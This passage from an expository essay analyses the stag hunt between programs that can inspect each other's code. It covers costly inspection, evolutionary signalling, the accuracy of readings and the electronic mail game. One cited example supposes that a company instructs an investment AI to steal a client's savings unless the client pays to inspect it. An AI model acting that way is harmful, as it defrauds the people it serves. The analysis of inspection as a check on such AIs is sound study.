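Under certain assumptions about beliefs, a player loses nothing in expectation by making her program more accommodating in this way. If both players do so, each is sure to get at least her lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. That guarantee may be poor in a bargaining problem, but it is the best possible in the main stag hunt, where the only efficient outcome is for both to hunt stag and get 4.

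This is probably the strongest reply to the pessimistic view, since it doesn't require players to predict each other's programs correctly. But it does require them to be certain that their partners won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. They must also choose the more accommodating program even when they expect it to do no better. This second assumption matters most in a stag hunt. A player who is sure her partner will submit a plain always-hare program expects a payoff of 3 whichever program she submits. If she breaks the tie by choosing the simpler program, and her partner does the same, both still hunt hare.

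The programs must also recognize each other as willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume they can do this by checking each other's code against a template, which brings back a milder form of the copy-matcher's problem. Players usually also need a common rule for picking among the outcomes they both accept, and DiGiovanni and colleagues compare agreeing on this rule to agreeing on a programming language. The hunters in the main stag hunt wouldn't need the rule, because one outcome is best for everyone, but they would still need the same template.

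### When inspection has a price

The argument so far has assumed that reading doesn't reduce a player's payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes games in which one player, here called the inspector, can give up an amount *c* of her payoff to learn exactly what her partner will do. She then makes her best response. The partner chooses without knowing whether she will inspect. In the main stag hunt, this gives the inspector a third option, giving up *c* and then matching her partner's choice.

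| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Inspect and match | 4 − *c*, 4 | 3 − *c*, 3 |

Let *p* again be the probability that the partner hunts stag. An inspector who knows the partner's choice in advance gets 4 if he hunts stag and 3 if he hunts hare, which averages 3 + *p* before any deduction for inspecting. Without inspecting, she would average the larger of 4*p* and 3. Inspection is worth the difference. That value rises from 0 when *p* is 0 to 0.5 when *p* is 1/2, peaks at 0.75 when *p* is 3/4, her assurance threshold, and falls back to 0 when *p* is 1.

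Kovařík and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the original game survives exactly when the price of inspection is at least what inspection would be worth in that equilibrium. When both players hunt hare, the inspector is already certain of her partner's choice, so inspection is worth nothing to her and the equilibrium survives at any price of zero or more. Her partner expects her to hunt hare without looking, and so has no reason to hunt stag. The stag equilibrium survives at the same prices for the same reason, so the players still have to choose between stag and hare.

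The full set of equilibria in the main stag hunt depends on the price as follows, leaving aside the borderline price of exactly 3/4.

| Price *c* | Equilibrium | Payoffs (inspector, partner) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Inspector inspects, partner hunts stag | 4 − *c*, 4 |
| 0 | Both hunt stag, whether or not the inspector looks first | 4, 4 |
| 0 | Both hunt hare, and the inspector looks first no more than 3/4 of the time | 3, 3 |
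| Between 0 and 3/4 | Both hunt stag without inspection | 4, 4 |
| Between 0 and 3/4 | Both hunt hare without inspection | 3, 3 |
| Between 0 and 3/4 | Inspector inspects with probability 3/4 and otherwise hunts hare, partner hunts stag with probability *c* | 3, 3 |
| Above 3/4 | Both hunt stag | 4, 4 |
| Above 3/4 | Both hunt hare | 3, 3 |
| Above 3/4 | Each hunts stag with probability 3/4 | 3, 3 |

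Hunting hare remains an equilibrium even if inspection doesn't reduce the inspector's payoff. An inspector who expects her partner to hunt hare gets the same payoff whether or not she looks, so she may not look. Her partner does at least as well by hunting hare unless he thinks she will look more than three quarters of the time.

At prices between 0 and 3/4 there is also an equilibrium in which the inspector sometimes inspects and otherwise hunts hare. She must be indifferent between inspecting, which earns 3 + *p* − *c*, and hunting hare, which earns 3, so *p*, the chance that her partner hunts stag, must equal the price *c*. Her partner gets 3 from hare. If he hunts stag, he gets 4 when she inspects and 0 when she doesn't, so he is indifferent only if she inspects three quarters of the time. Both earn 3 on average, the same as if they had both hunted hare. At a price of 0.1, they catch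 the stag in 7.5% of hunts, and in another 2.5% the partner hunts it alone.

In this equilibrium, the inspector doesn't look more often when the price of looking falls, because her rate of inspection depends only on what keeps her partner indifferent. Kovařík and colleagues show that this holds in general, except at a few prices where the equilibrium changes abruptly. Her partner responds to a lower price by hunting stag less often. The pattern is the same with Aumann's payoffs, where the inspector looks seven times in nine.

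This third equilibrium matters more as a tipping point than as a prediction. If the inspector thinks her partner will hunt stag with a probability even slightly above *c*, she should inspect rather than hunt hare. When *c* is 0.1, a 10% chance of stag makes inspecting as good as hunting hare, whereas hunting stag blindly requires a 75% chance. A low *c* therefore makes it much easier for her to leave the hare equilibrium. Her partner can't inspect her, so he should still hunt stag only if he is at least 75% sure that she will either inspect or hunt stag without inspecting. How low *c* must be for stag to become risk-dominant is a separate question from whether hare remains an equilibrium.

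### Two positive results that don't apply

Kovařík and colleagues prove that inspection can make both players better off in a large class of games, but the stag hunt is not one of them. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings. She could let a company's AI invest the money for a profit of $50,000, which she and the company would split, but the company may have told the AI to steal everything. Without inspection, Alice turns the offer down. If she can pay $7,000 to check what the AI will do, there is an equilibrium in which she checks five times in six and the AI steals only 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

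Their theorem extends this to every generalized trust game, provided that inspecting reduces the inspector's payoff by a small enough amount and that, when she has several best responses, her partner does equally well under each. A game qualifies if both players would do strictly better than in any of its equilibria when the partner commits to an action and the inspector sees it before responding. The stag hunt doesn't qualify, because a hunter who commits to stag brings about a payoff of 4 each, and the game already has an equilibrium that pays this. The theorem covers games in which inspection makes cooperation possible. In a stag hunt, the players can already cooperate in equilibrium, but their difficulty is that hunting hare is also an equilibrium.

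*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the other result, for an inspector who learns the probabilities with which her partner's program acts but not the action itself. If the program plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing at random, she learns only that each move is equally likely. Under this weaker inspection, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium at any positive price. In the stag hunt, these include the equilibrium where each player hunts stag with probability 3/4. Inspection that revealed the action would rule it out at any price below 3/4.

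The 2024 paper also shows that when inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff only slightly, coordination games have new equilibria that give both players more than mixing over all their options would. However, it defines a coordination game as one in which both players get nothing when their choices don't match. In a stag hunt, the hare hunter gets 3 when they don't match, and this advantage disappears. The equilibrium in which the inspector sometimes looks gives both hunters 3, exactly what they would get by mixing without inspection. Kovařík and colleagues also say that which equilibrium players will choose is largely outside the scope of their work.

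### Paying the inspector to look

A negative price does remove the hare equilibrium. Suppose someone pays the inspector 0.01 to inspect. She then gets 4.01 instead of 4 if her partner hunts stag, and 3.01 instead of 3 if he hunts hare, so inspecting is her best choice whatever he does. If he knows about the payment, he can work out that she will inspect and match him. He gets 4 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so he hunts stag. The only equilibrium left is the one in which she inspects and both hunt stag, as Kovařík and colleagues note in their 2023 paper. The partner might pay for the inspection himself, since moving from hare to stag is worth 1 to him.

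In theory the payment can be almost any size, as long as it more than covers the inspector's costs and she does the work. According to the 2024 paper, this probably can't be arranged in practice, because an inspector paid to analyze a program will be tempted to put in less effort and keep some of the money. In a stag hunt that temptation is strongest when she expects hare, since she then sees nothing to gain from inspecting carefully. If she can collect the payment without inspecting, she again bears the cost of any real inspection herself, and both players can still settle on hare.

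## Whether mistakes and evolution favour stag once programs can be read

Hunting hare remains an equilibrium when programs read each other, but it depends on each player being certain what the other will submit. Game theorists often test an equilibrium by slightly reducing that certainty. They suppose that players sometimes submit the wrong program, or that a population tries many programs and copies the ones that earn the most. An equilibrium is a poor prediction if such a small disturbance can upset it.

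### Ruling out weakly dominated programs

One program weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against every partner program and better against at least one. In the main table, the proof searcher weakly dominates the always-hare program as long as running the proof searcher doesn't lower its payoff.

This makes the hare equilibrium sensitive to mistakes. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the partner will accidentally submit an always-stag program makes the proof searcher the better choice.

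Weak dominance also rules out every other pair of programs that could keep both players hunting hare. Such a pair is in equilibrium only if neither program would ever join a partner in a stag hunt. Neither program then ever gets a payoff above 3, so the proof searcher weakly dominates both. If players avoid weakly dominated programs and don't choose at random, both hunt stag in every remaining equilibrium.

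However, players can avoid every dominated program and still fail to reach one of these equilibria. No program dominates a copy-matcher, because only an exact copy can get 4 against it. Two players may therefore submit different copy-matchers. Eliminating dominated programs repeatedly doesn't help, because each copy-matcher remains the only best reply to itself.

With Aumann's payoffs, weak dominance doesn't rule out any program. For any program, there is a possible partner that hunts stag only when it reads exactly that program's code. That program gets 8 or 9 against this partner, while any other program gets at most 7. Every program, including the always-hare program, is therefore the best choice against some partner. With the main table's payoffs, this argument doesn't work for the always-hare program, because it gets 3 even when its partner hunts stag.

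A partner that hunts stag only with a program that always hunts hare would be very strange, and a player might reasonably ignore it. Under Aumann's payoffs, the proof searcher earns 2 more than the always-hare program against another proof searcher, 1 more against an always-stag program, and 1 less against the strange partner. Even a player who takes the strange partner into account should therefore submit a proof searcher if they expect to meet more proof searchers than strange partners.

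A more practical difficulty is that inspection uses resources. If running the proof searcher lowers its payoff by 0.01, it gets 2.99 instead of 3 against the always-hare program and no longer dominates that program. Mistakes then upset the hare equilibrium only if they produce a recognizable stag hunter more than 1% of the time.

### How cheap inspection has to be

Risk dominance is one way to compare the equilibria when inspecting lowers a player's payoff. Kovařík and colleagues describe the kind of inspector used below, but the calculation is not theirs. Let *a* be each player's payoff from a successful stag hunt, *b* the payoff from hare, and *c* the amount that inspecting subtracts from the inspector's payoff. The inspector either inspects and matches her partner's choice or hunts hare without looking. Her partner chooses between stag and hare.

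| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and match | *a* − *c*, *a* | *b* − *c*, *b* |
| Hunt hare | *b*, 0 | *b*, *b* |

If *c* is less than *a* − *b*, there are two equilibria without randomization. In one, she inspects and both hunt stag. An inspector who deviates from it loses *a* − *b* − *c*, and a partner who deviates loses *a* − *b*. In the other, both hunt hare. An inspector who deviates from that one loses only *c*, since she pays to learn what she already expected, but a partner who deviates loses *b*. Stag is risk-dominant if the first pair of losses has the larger product:

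(*a* − *b* − *c*)(*a* − *b*) > *cb*, which simplifies to *c* < (*a* − *b*)²/*a*.

In the main table, *a* is 4 and *b* is 3, so stag is risk-dominant when inspection reduces the inspecting player's payoff by less than 1/4. If the reduction is 0.1, the product of the deviation losses is 0.9 for stag and 0.3 for hare, compared with 1 and 9 without inspection.

The result is easier to see from how confident each player has to be. In the main table, the inspector's threshold for looking is *c* and her partner's threshold for hunting stag is 3/4. Stag is risk-dominant when these sum to less than 1. Inspection doesn't lower the partner's threshold, but it lowers the inspector's enough that the sum can fall below 1.

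The limit on how much inspection can reduce a player's payoff falls quickly as the hare becomes more valuable. If a hare is worth 90% of a share in the stag, the reduction has to be less than 1% of that share. Under Aumann's payoffs, the same method gives a limit of 2/9, or about 2.5% of the payoff from stag, compared with about 6% in the main table.

The two-by-two table leaves out the inspector's option of hunting stag without looking. She would prefer that option if she were certain that her partner would hunt stag, so inspecting while he hunts stag isn't an equilibrium of the full game for any positive *c*. Harsanyi and Selten's imaginary observer provides a check that includes this option. The inspector hunts hare only if she thinks the chance that her partner hunts stag is below *c*, so the observer expects her to hunt hare with probability *c*. As before, the observer expects the partner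 to hunt stag a quarter of the time. Against such a partner, inspecting earns 3.25 − *c*, compared with 3 for hare and 1 for hunting stag without looking. If the partner expects the inspector to join him in hunting stag with probability 1 − *c*, he gets 4(1 − *c*) from stag and 3 from hare. Both players move towards stag exactly when *c* is below 1/4.

The calculation is also limited by its assumptions that inspection is always accurate and that the partner knows the cost of inspecting. The long-run result of Kandori, Mailath and Rob does not directly apply here, because it is for symmetric games and only one player in this game can inspect.

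### Messages between programs that make mistakes

Mistakes can have a stronger effect if programs send each other messages before they act. Anderlini's *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games* (1995) proves that, under certain assumptions, only the efficient outcome survives. The theorem covers both the main stag hunt and Aumann's version because it applies to two-player games in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair.

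Each player submits a program that sends one free message, which can be any whole number, and then chooses an action after receiving the partner's number. The programs don't see each other's code, and a message may be misleading. With some small probability, each player submits a program drawn at random instead of the intended one, and both players know how likely each mistaken program is.

Suppose that both players intend to hunt hare. One of them can do better with a program that works as follows:

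1. It calculates how likely its player is to submit it by mistake. Suppose that this happens in one mistake out of every million.
2. It lists programs that would hunt hare in reply to at least one message. It stops when all such programs missing from the list have a combined probability much lower than its own, say less than one in a hundred million.
3. It runs each listed program to find out what number it would send. It adds up all these numbers and the number that the player's intended program would send, then adds one. It sends the result, which is larger than any of them.
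4. It hunts stag, whatever number it receives.

A partner who receives this number can rule out the intended program and every program on the list. The sender could still be an unlisted program that might hunt hare, but the program just described is over a hundred times more likely, so the partner can be more than 99% sure that the sender will hunt stag. Odds of more than three to one would be enough for the partner to hunt stag in the main table, and more than seven to one under Aumann's payoffs. Anderlini notes that the riskier the efficient equilibrium is, the more complex the message has to be.

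The partner's best reply is to hunt stag, so the player who sends this number gets 4 unless the partner makes a mistake of his own, compared with about 3 if she hunts hare as planned. If the lowest possible payoff is 0, switching is worthwhile as long as mistakes happen less than 20% of the time, and hunting hare is then no longer an equilibrium. This works even under Aumann's payoffs, where a hare hunter would like to pass for a stag hunter, because the number is chosen as one that players who are likely to hunt hare don't send.

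The first step seems circular, since the program's probability depends on its code, and the code has to calculate that probability. A standard theorem about computable functions shows that a program can refer to itself in this way.

The theorem needs the mistakes. Without them, neither player expects an unplanned message, and the rules of probability don't determine what a player should infer from one, so both players can ignore all messages and hunt hare. Ordinary mistakes aren't enough either, because every number a player could send might be more likely to come from a hare hunter than from a stag hunter. Anderlini avoids this by restricting players to computer programs. All programs fit in a single list, and the probabilities of the later ones must eventually become very small, so a program has to examine only finitely many hare hunters to find a number that almost none of them send. The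 theorem also requires a way to compute the probability of each mistake and to list the potential hare hunters among the mistaken programs.

The least natural assumption is about which mistakes players make. For every level of confidence a partner might require, players must sometimes accidentally submit one of the elaborate programs described above. But the mistakes can't include every program, because no computer can list all the programs that would sometimes hunt hare. Anderlini shows that infinitely many of these programs must be left out, along with infinitely many others. Any pattern of mistakes has a permitted pattern arbitrarily close to it, but he warns that this makes the restriction look weaker than it is. He also calls his proof that an equilibrium exists unsatisfactory, because it uses only mistakes that never produce a hare hunter. The theorem is good evidence that hare is fragile,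 but it is hard to say whether anyone's mistakes would take the required form.

*Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1997) extends the argument to larger groups that play the same game forever and care only about their long-run payoffs. Actions in early rounds take the place of messages. A player who wants to reveal a plan to cooperate works through a list of uncooperative programs, and in each round takes an action that the next program on the list would not take. After enough rounds, the others can rule out all the likely uncooperative programs.

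In a group of three, it isn't enough for one player to reveal her intentions, since the second may still doubt the third. Anderlini and Sabourian therefore have the players take turns. Once the first two have revealed their intentions, the third does best by cooperating. The second can foresee this, so she benefits from revealing hers after the first has done so, and the first can foresee that in turn. The same reasoning works for any finite number of players, but not for an infinite number, because there is no last player to start from.

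### Mutants that recognize each other

Evolution can favour stag even if no player works out what a message means. If players meet at random and strategies spread when they earn more than average, ordinary stag hunting and hare hunting are each stable against a few mutants, as Skyrms notes.

*Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) adds a mutant that sends a free signal and checks whether its partner sends it too. In the stag hunt, this mutant hunts stag with partners that signal and hare with everyone else. If mutants make up 1% of a population of hare hunters, they earn 3.01 on average and the hare hunters earn 3. The mutants spread from any starting number, whereas unconditional stag hunters spread only if they make up more than 75% of the population. But the mutants' advantage is tiny at first, and in a small population bad luck could easily eliminate them before it grew.

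Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) reach a similar conclusion about preferences in *Evolution of Preferences*. In their model, players act on their own preferences, but the game's actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. If players can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable, so in the stag hunt both players hunt stag. If they can't, it is also stable for both to hunt hare.

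Signals of this kind have also emerged without anyone designing them. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* describes strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that evolved on a computer. Some came to defect early in a match as a signal, then cooperate with partners that used the same strategy. This signal was risky because some other strategies punished a single defection for the rest of the match.

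### Whether others can imitate the signal

One objection is that a hare hunter could send the signal too. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* describes a similar problem that biologists raised about animals that make threats before a fight. If rivals always retreat from a threat, an animal that threatens whether or not it intends to attack will win every contest. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, imitators who receive cooperation but defect do better than the mutants they imitate, and Robson concludes that signalling can produce cooperation only temporarily.

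Imitation is much less of a threat in a stag hunt. In the main table, an imitator gets 3 from every partner, while an honest signaller gets 4 from each honest signaller it meets and 0 from each imitator. Honest signallers do better as long as imitators make up less than a quarter of those who send the signal. Under Aumann's payoffs, an imitator gets 8 by exploiting an honest signaller, but two honest signallers get 9 each, so honest signallers still do better if imitators make up less than an eighth.

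The mutants are in more danger if hare hunters were using the signal before the mutants appeared. These hare hunters needn't be trying to deceive anyone, because a signal that nobody responds to can spread by chance if sending it doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. If they make up 1% of the population, then with the main table's payoffs the mutants earn less than the hare hunters until the mutants exceed 3%. Small groups of mutants therefore need a signal that hardly anyone else uses.

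Whether such a signal is available depends on the game. Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, summarizes earlier results by Schlag and by Banerjee and Weibull on games in which players do best by choosing the same action. If there are two actions, as in the stag hunt, and many possible messages, only outcomes close to the efficient one are stable, which is encouraging for stag. But with three or more actions, a population can get stuck at an inefficient outcome by using every message.

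Heller gives an example in which both players get 3, 2 or 1 if they match on the first, second or third action, and nothing if they don't match. Each player first sends a random message. If two players send the same message, they take the third action, and otherwise they take the second. With four messages, they average 1.75, although they could get 3. Mutants can't use a new message to signal that they are different, because every message is already in use. If one message becomes more common, its senders meet each other more often and get only 1 when they do, so the population returns to an even mix. Heller shows that small, smoothly varying penalties for lying don't remove this outcome. A stag hunt with a third kind of prey might therefore be harder to solve than the two-action version.

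Reading code answers the imitation objection well, because the signal is then the program that makes the choice. Anderlini describes earlier work by McAfee and Howard in which programs must reveal their true code before they play, and only cooperation is evolutionarily stable, even in the prisoner's dilemma. His own theorem allows misleading messages and doesn't extend to the prisoner's dilemma. This protection depends on reading the code accurately and on the code shown being the code that runs.

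### Simulated populations of programs

Duclaux and colleagues simulated evolution among eight programs that can read each other. The eight were an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, the proof searcher, the trusting program, and four programs that run their partner against simple opponents to see how it behaves. They played a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets −1. Programs that earned more than average grew as a share of the population.

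All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. The proof searcher always made up at least 15% of the final population. In 955 runs, it ended up alongside unconditional cooperators and a program that does whatever its partner would do to an unconditional cooperator.

The result changed slightly when Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, each of which cooperates with everyone except one particular program. One of them defects only against the proof searcher, so it rewards unconditional defectors and penalizes their main rival. Full cooperation then emerged from 97.5% of starting populations, and 23 populations were still stuck at defection after very long simulations. With the original eight programs and a different assumption about an unsolved question in proof length, full cooperation emerged from 95.9%.

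These simulations are much better evidence that cooperation wins in a varied population than that a few conditional cooperators can change one that has already settled on defection. Each run started from a mixture of the eight programs, drawn uniformly from all possible mixtures. Unconditional defectors make up more than half of such a mixture only once in 128 draws, or in about eight of the 1,000 runs. They make up more than 90% only once in ten million draws.

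The percentages don't carry over to a stag hunt either. The programs would choose the same actions under new names, but their payoffs would differ, and payoffs determine which programs spread. A simple calculation using the main table gives some idea of what would happen. Suppose that a population contains always-stag programs, proof searchers and always-hare programs, and that inspection is free. The proof searcher earns more than the always-hare program by an amount equal to the combined share of proof searchers and always-stag programs. It earns more than the always-stag program by three times the share of always-hare programs. Its share therefore grows relative to both, and the always-hare program dies out from any starting population that includes all three. The change is slow if the population begins with very few proof searchers and always-stag programs.

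This changes if each proof search lowers the searcher's payoff by 0.1. The proof searcher then gains on the always-hare program only when stag hunters and proof searchers together make up more than 10% of the population, so a population made up almost entirely of hare hunters stays where it is. If the population does move towards stag and fewer than about 3% of programs always hunt hare, the always-stag program does better than the proof searcher because it avoids the 0.1 loss, and it gradually takes over. Defectors could invade and exploit a population of unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the main stag hunt the always-hare program can invade a population of unconditional stag hunters only by making up more than a quarter of it at once.

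## Who must inspect whom, and how accurately

In the simulated populations, every program could read every other without error. But for two hunters to cooperate, it can be enough for one to read the other, even with some errors, as long as the one being read knows it is being read.

### When only one player can read

When someone pays the inspector to look, her partner hunts stag because he knows that she will match him. Anything else that makes him sure she will look works just as well. He only has to know that she looks and that she prefers a payoff of 4 to one of 3, so he doesn't have to read her program or count on her goodwill. The same reasoning works under Aumann's payoffs, where he gets 9 by hunting stag and 7 by hunting hare.

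One-way reading also avoids the regress in which each program waits for the other. The partner's program hunts stag without reading anything, and the inspector responds to a choice that is already fixed. A person could therefore inspect a program and hunt with it, even though the program can't read the person.

The arrangement breaks down if the partner doubts that the inspector will read him. If she hunts hare whenever she doesn't read him, he has to be more than 75% sure of being read. Without inspection, he would need the same confidence that she will hunt stag. If he thinks she is equally likely to hunt either animal when she doesn't read him, he only has to be more than 50% sure of being read. An inspection he doesn't know about saves her from hunting stag alone, but gives him no new reason to hunt stag.

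Mutual inspection helps in a stag hunt because one player can check that the other's program inspects its partner before acting. The player doesn't have to work out what that program would do against anyone else.

A line of one-way readings can coordinate a larger hunt. Suppose a hunt needs all ten hunters, and each one after the first reads the choice of the hunter before. The tenth hunts stag if she sees that the ninth will. The ninth can count on this, so he hunts stag if he sees that the eighth will, and the same reasoning runs back to the first hunter, who reads nobody. Nine readings are enough, compared with 90 if everyone read everyone else. However, the hunt fails if any reader doesn't recognize that the hunter before will hunt stag. The first hunter can be 75% sure that the whole group will hunt stag only if each reader recognizes a stag hunter about 97% of the time.

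### How accurate a reading has to be

A reading can miss a stag hunter or mistake a hare hunter for one. Let *t* be the chance that it reports stag when the partner will hunt stag, and *f* the chance that it reports stag when he will hunt hare. Let *p* be the chance of stag that the inspector would have given before reading. If she hunts stag after a report of stag and hare otherwise, she gains 1 over always hunting hare each time she correctly recognizes a stag hunter, and loses 3 each time she is fooled. Her average gain is

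*pt* − 3(1 − *p*)*f*,

which is positive only if *f*/*t* is below *p*/(3(1 − *p*)). If *p* is 1/2, false positives can be at most a third as common as true positives. If *p* is 1/10, they can be at most one twenty-seventh as common. Under Aumann's payoffs, a mistake loses 7 instead of 3, so the limits are stricter.

| Chance of stag before reading | Limit on *f*/*t*, main table | Limit on *f* if *t* is 90%, main table | Limit on *f*/*t*, Aumann's payoffs |
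|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 30% | 1/7 |
| 1/4 | 1/9 | 10% | 1/21 |
| 1/10 | 1/27 | 3.3% | 1/63 |
| 1/100 | 1/297 | 0.3% | 1/693 |

Suspicious players need much more accurate inspections than trusting ones. Suppose an inspection recognizes 90% of stag hunters but mistakes 10% of hare hunters for stag hunters. That is easily accurate enough for an inspector who initially thinks the other player has a 1/2 chance of hunting stag. If she initially puts the chance at 1/10, half of all reports of stag are false, so she hunts hare whatever the inspection shows.

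The partner cares about false negatives. If she follows the reading, stag is worth 4*t* to him, so *t* has to be above 3/4 for him to prefer it, however rare false positives are. The two players can therefore disagree about how strict the test should be. If the suspicious inspector demands that he pass the same test twice, and errors are independent, *t* becomes 81% and the false positive rate becomes 1%. That is accurate enough for her, and stag is still worth 3.24 to him. If she demands a third pass, *t* falls to 72.9%, stag is worth only 2.92 to him, and he does better to submit a hare program. Assuming independent errors is also optimistic, since a method that misreads a program once will often misread it again.

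A mediocre reading can even stop players who trust each other from hunting stag together. Suppose an inspector starts out 90% sure of her partner, and her reading has *t* = 70% and *f* = 5%. After an unfavourable report, she is 74% sure of him, just under the threshold, so she hunts hare. Without the reading, she would have hunted stag, and he would have got 4 by joining her. With it, she turns away 30% of stag hunters, so hunting stag is worth only 2.8 to him on average. If he knows this, he will hunt hare.

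### Seeing the choice or only its probability

An inspector may be able to learn only how likely a program is to hunt stag, because the program makes a random draw that she can't predict. In some games this makes inspection useless. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues' 2024 paper, Bob asks Alice to lend his robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, each of them gains $20,000, and if it defects, Bob takes her money. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn how often the robot cooperates. She would lend to a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, and Bob would make more from it than from one that always cooperates. He can keep lowering the rate to 83.3%, where the loan is only just worth making. Alice then can't recover her $2,000, so she has no reason to inspect, and in the only equilibrium she refuses the loan. If she could also make a smaller and safer loan, Bob would have to stop at about 88%,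 since below that she would switch to the smaller one, and inspection could then help both of them.

In a stag hunt, the partner has no reason to make his program hunt stag less than 100% of the time. Suppose it hunts stag with probability *q* and the inspector learns *q*. If *q* is at least 3/4, she hunts stag and he averages 3 + *q*. If it is lower, she hunts hare and he averages 3 − 3*q*. He does best with *q* = 1, and lowering it to 0.99 reduces his average by 0.01. He also does best with *q* = 1 under Aumann's payoffs, where he averages 8 + *q* once she is willing to hunt stag. An inspector who can see only the probability will therefore see 100% and know that he will hunt stag.

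A partner can also be more willing to take part when the inspection reveals less. Kovařík and colleagues imagine that Bob has to keep his profits behind a password. If Alice could predict every random draw, she could work out the password and take the money, so Bob would refuse to deal with her. But if she learns only the probabilities, a random password protects him. A hunter with such a secret could reasonably allow the weaker inspection and refuse the stronger one.

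### Doubts about what the other player knows

If the partner has to know that the inspector has read his code or weights, she can tell him, but she may then wonder whether he got the message, and he may wonder whether she knows that he did. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that any finite number of confirmations can leave players unable to coordinate. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, retell his argument with two generals who must attack together, and the same argument applies to players in a stag hunt.

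Suppose that there is no deer in the forest 10% of the time, in which case anyone who hunts stag gets nothing. One hunter, the scout, finds out whether there is a deer. If there is, her computer automatically sends her partner a message. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost, which happens to 1% of them. Each hunter sees how many messages their own computer has sent. With the main table's payoffs, the reasoning goes like this:

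1. A scout who finds no deer hunts hare.
2. A partner who receives nothing thinks that there is probably no deer. The chance of that was 10%, compared with 0.9% for a deer and a lost message. He hunts hare.
3. A scout who has seen a deer but receives no confirmation doesn't know whether her message got lost or his reply did. Her message is slightly more likely to be the lost one, because his reply could get lost only if hers arrived. She is therefore less than 50% sure that he will hunt stag, and she needs 75%. She hunts hare.
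4. A partner who has confirmed the message but hears nothing more is in the same position. His confirmation is slightly more likely to have gone missing than her reply, and in that case she hunts hare. So does he.

The same argument applies to any number of messages, so both hunters take the hare even though about a hundred messages get through on average when there is a deer. A more reliable network doesn't help, because whoever sent the last message always thinks it slightly more likely that this message got lost than that the reply did. But the argument depends on hare being risk-dominant. If a hare were worth 1, a scout without a confirmation would need to be only 25% sure that her partner would hunt stag, and it would be an equilibrium for both to hunt stag after a single message.

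*Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) shows that the problem also persists when messages are timed more realistically, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

Morris and Shin point out that none of this would matter if the generals followed orders. The best orders would have one general attack whenever the enemy is unprepared and the other attack after a single message. With the hunters' numbers, both hunters would then go after the stag in 89.1% of hunts. The difficulty arises because the scout reconsiders when no confirmation arrives. Morris and Shin therefore expect computer protocols to coordinate more easily than people with interests of their own.

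Programs that read each other can give the hunters this advantage. The scout could submit a program that hunts stag whenever there is a deer, and her partner one that hunts stag if a message arrives. Each program switches to hare if the other's code is different. The scout then averages 3.86 and her partner 3.89. The scout might prefer to hunt hare when she hears nothing, but her partner's program would detect that change in her code and hunt hare, leaving her with 3. The two programs are therefore in equilibrium. This works because neither player doubts that the programs read each other correctly. If they did, confirming each successful reading would lead back to the same problem.

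### How much shared belief is enough

Players can coordinate without certainty at every level of belief about each other's beliefs. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced a weaker condition than common knowledge, called common *p*-belief. A claim is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone does, and so on without end. To establish this without checking every level, it is enough to find an event that, whenever it happens, makes everyone at least *p* sure both that it has happened and that the claim is true. A public announcement is the usual example. According to Morris and Shin, common *p*-belief with *p* close enough to 1 is both sufficient and necessary for players with their own interests to coordinate approximately.

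In the main stag hunt, the relevant *p* is 3/4. In the electronic mail game, the existence of the deer is never common *p*-belief for any *p* above 1/2, however many messages arrive. This is because when any event that implies there is a deer only just happens, one of the hunters thinks it more likely that it didn't. For example, if exactly twenty messages arrive, one hunter thinks it more likely that fewer than twenty did.

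*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) gives a general test for when doubt of this kind forces players into one equilibrium. An equilibrium is *p*-dominant if each player's part in it is a best response whenever she assigns probability at least *p* to the others playing theirs. In the main table, both hunting stag is 3/4-dominant and both hunting hare is 1/4-dominant. Belief potential measures how far a doubt can spread. The hunters' doubt starts from the case where there is no deer. In every situation, some chain of the form "she thinks it likely that he thinks it likely that..." leads back to that case, and the belief potential is the highest probability that every link in such chains can reach. If hare's *p* is below the belief potential, both players hunt hare. This happens in the mail game, where each link has a probability slightly above 1/2, well above hare's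 1/4.

### Private readings and public reports

Doubt can spread without messages if both players privately measure the same thing. Economists call these models global games. An early example is van Damme and Carlsson's argument about hunters who estimate the value of a hare. The same reasoning applies to inspection when the two programs share a possible fault.

Suppose that both hunters use the same base model and start with no firm idea of how well it works. Let θ be the chance that a hunt succeeds when both go after the stag, so that a joint hunt is worth 4θ on average. Each hunter tests the model privately and gets an estimate of θ with a small error. A hunter whose estimate is below 3/4 takes the hare whatever the partner does. The same reasoning as in van Damme and Carlsson's argument then extends this choice to higher estimates. At each step stag is worth at most about 2θ, which can't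 be more than 2, while a hare is worth 3, so the argument continues up to an estimate of 1. Both hunters therefore take the hare even if their tests show that the model almost never fails. If a hare were worth 1, the argument would stop at an estimate of 1/2.

With a single published test, neither hunter has to worry that the other has seen a lower figure, even if the test is less accurate than the private ones. If the published figure is 95%, each hunter knows that the other has seen 95%. Stag is worth 3.8 to a hunter whose partner also hunts it, so both hunting stag is an equilibrium again, although both hunting hare is still one too.

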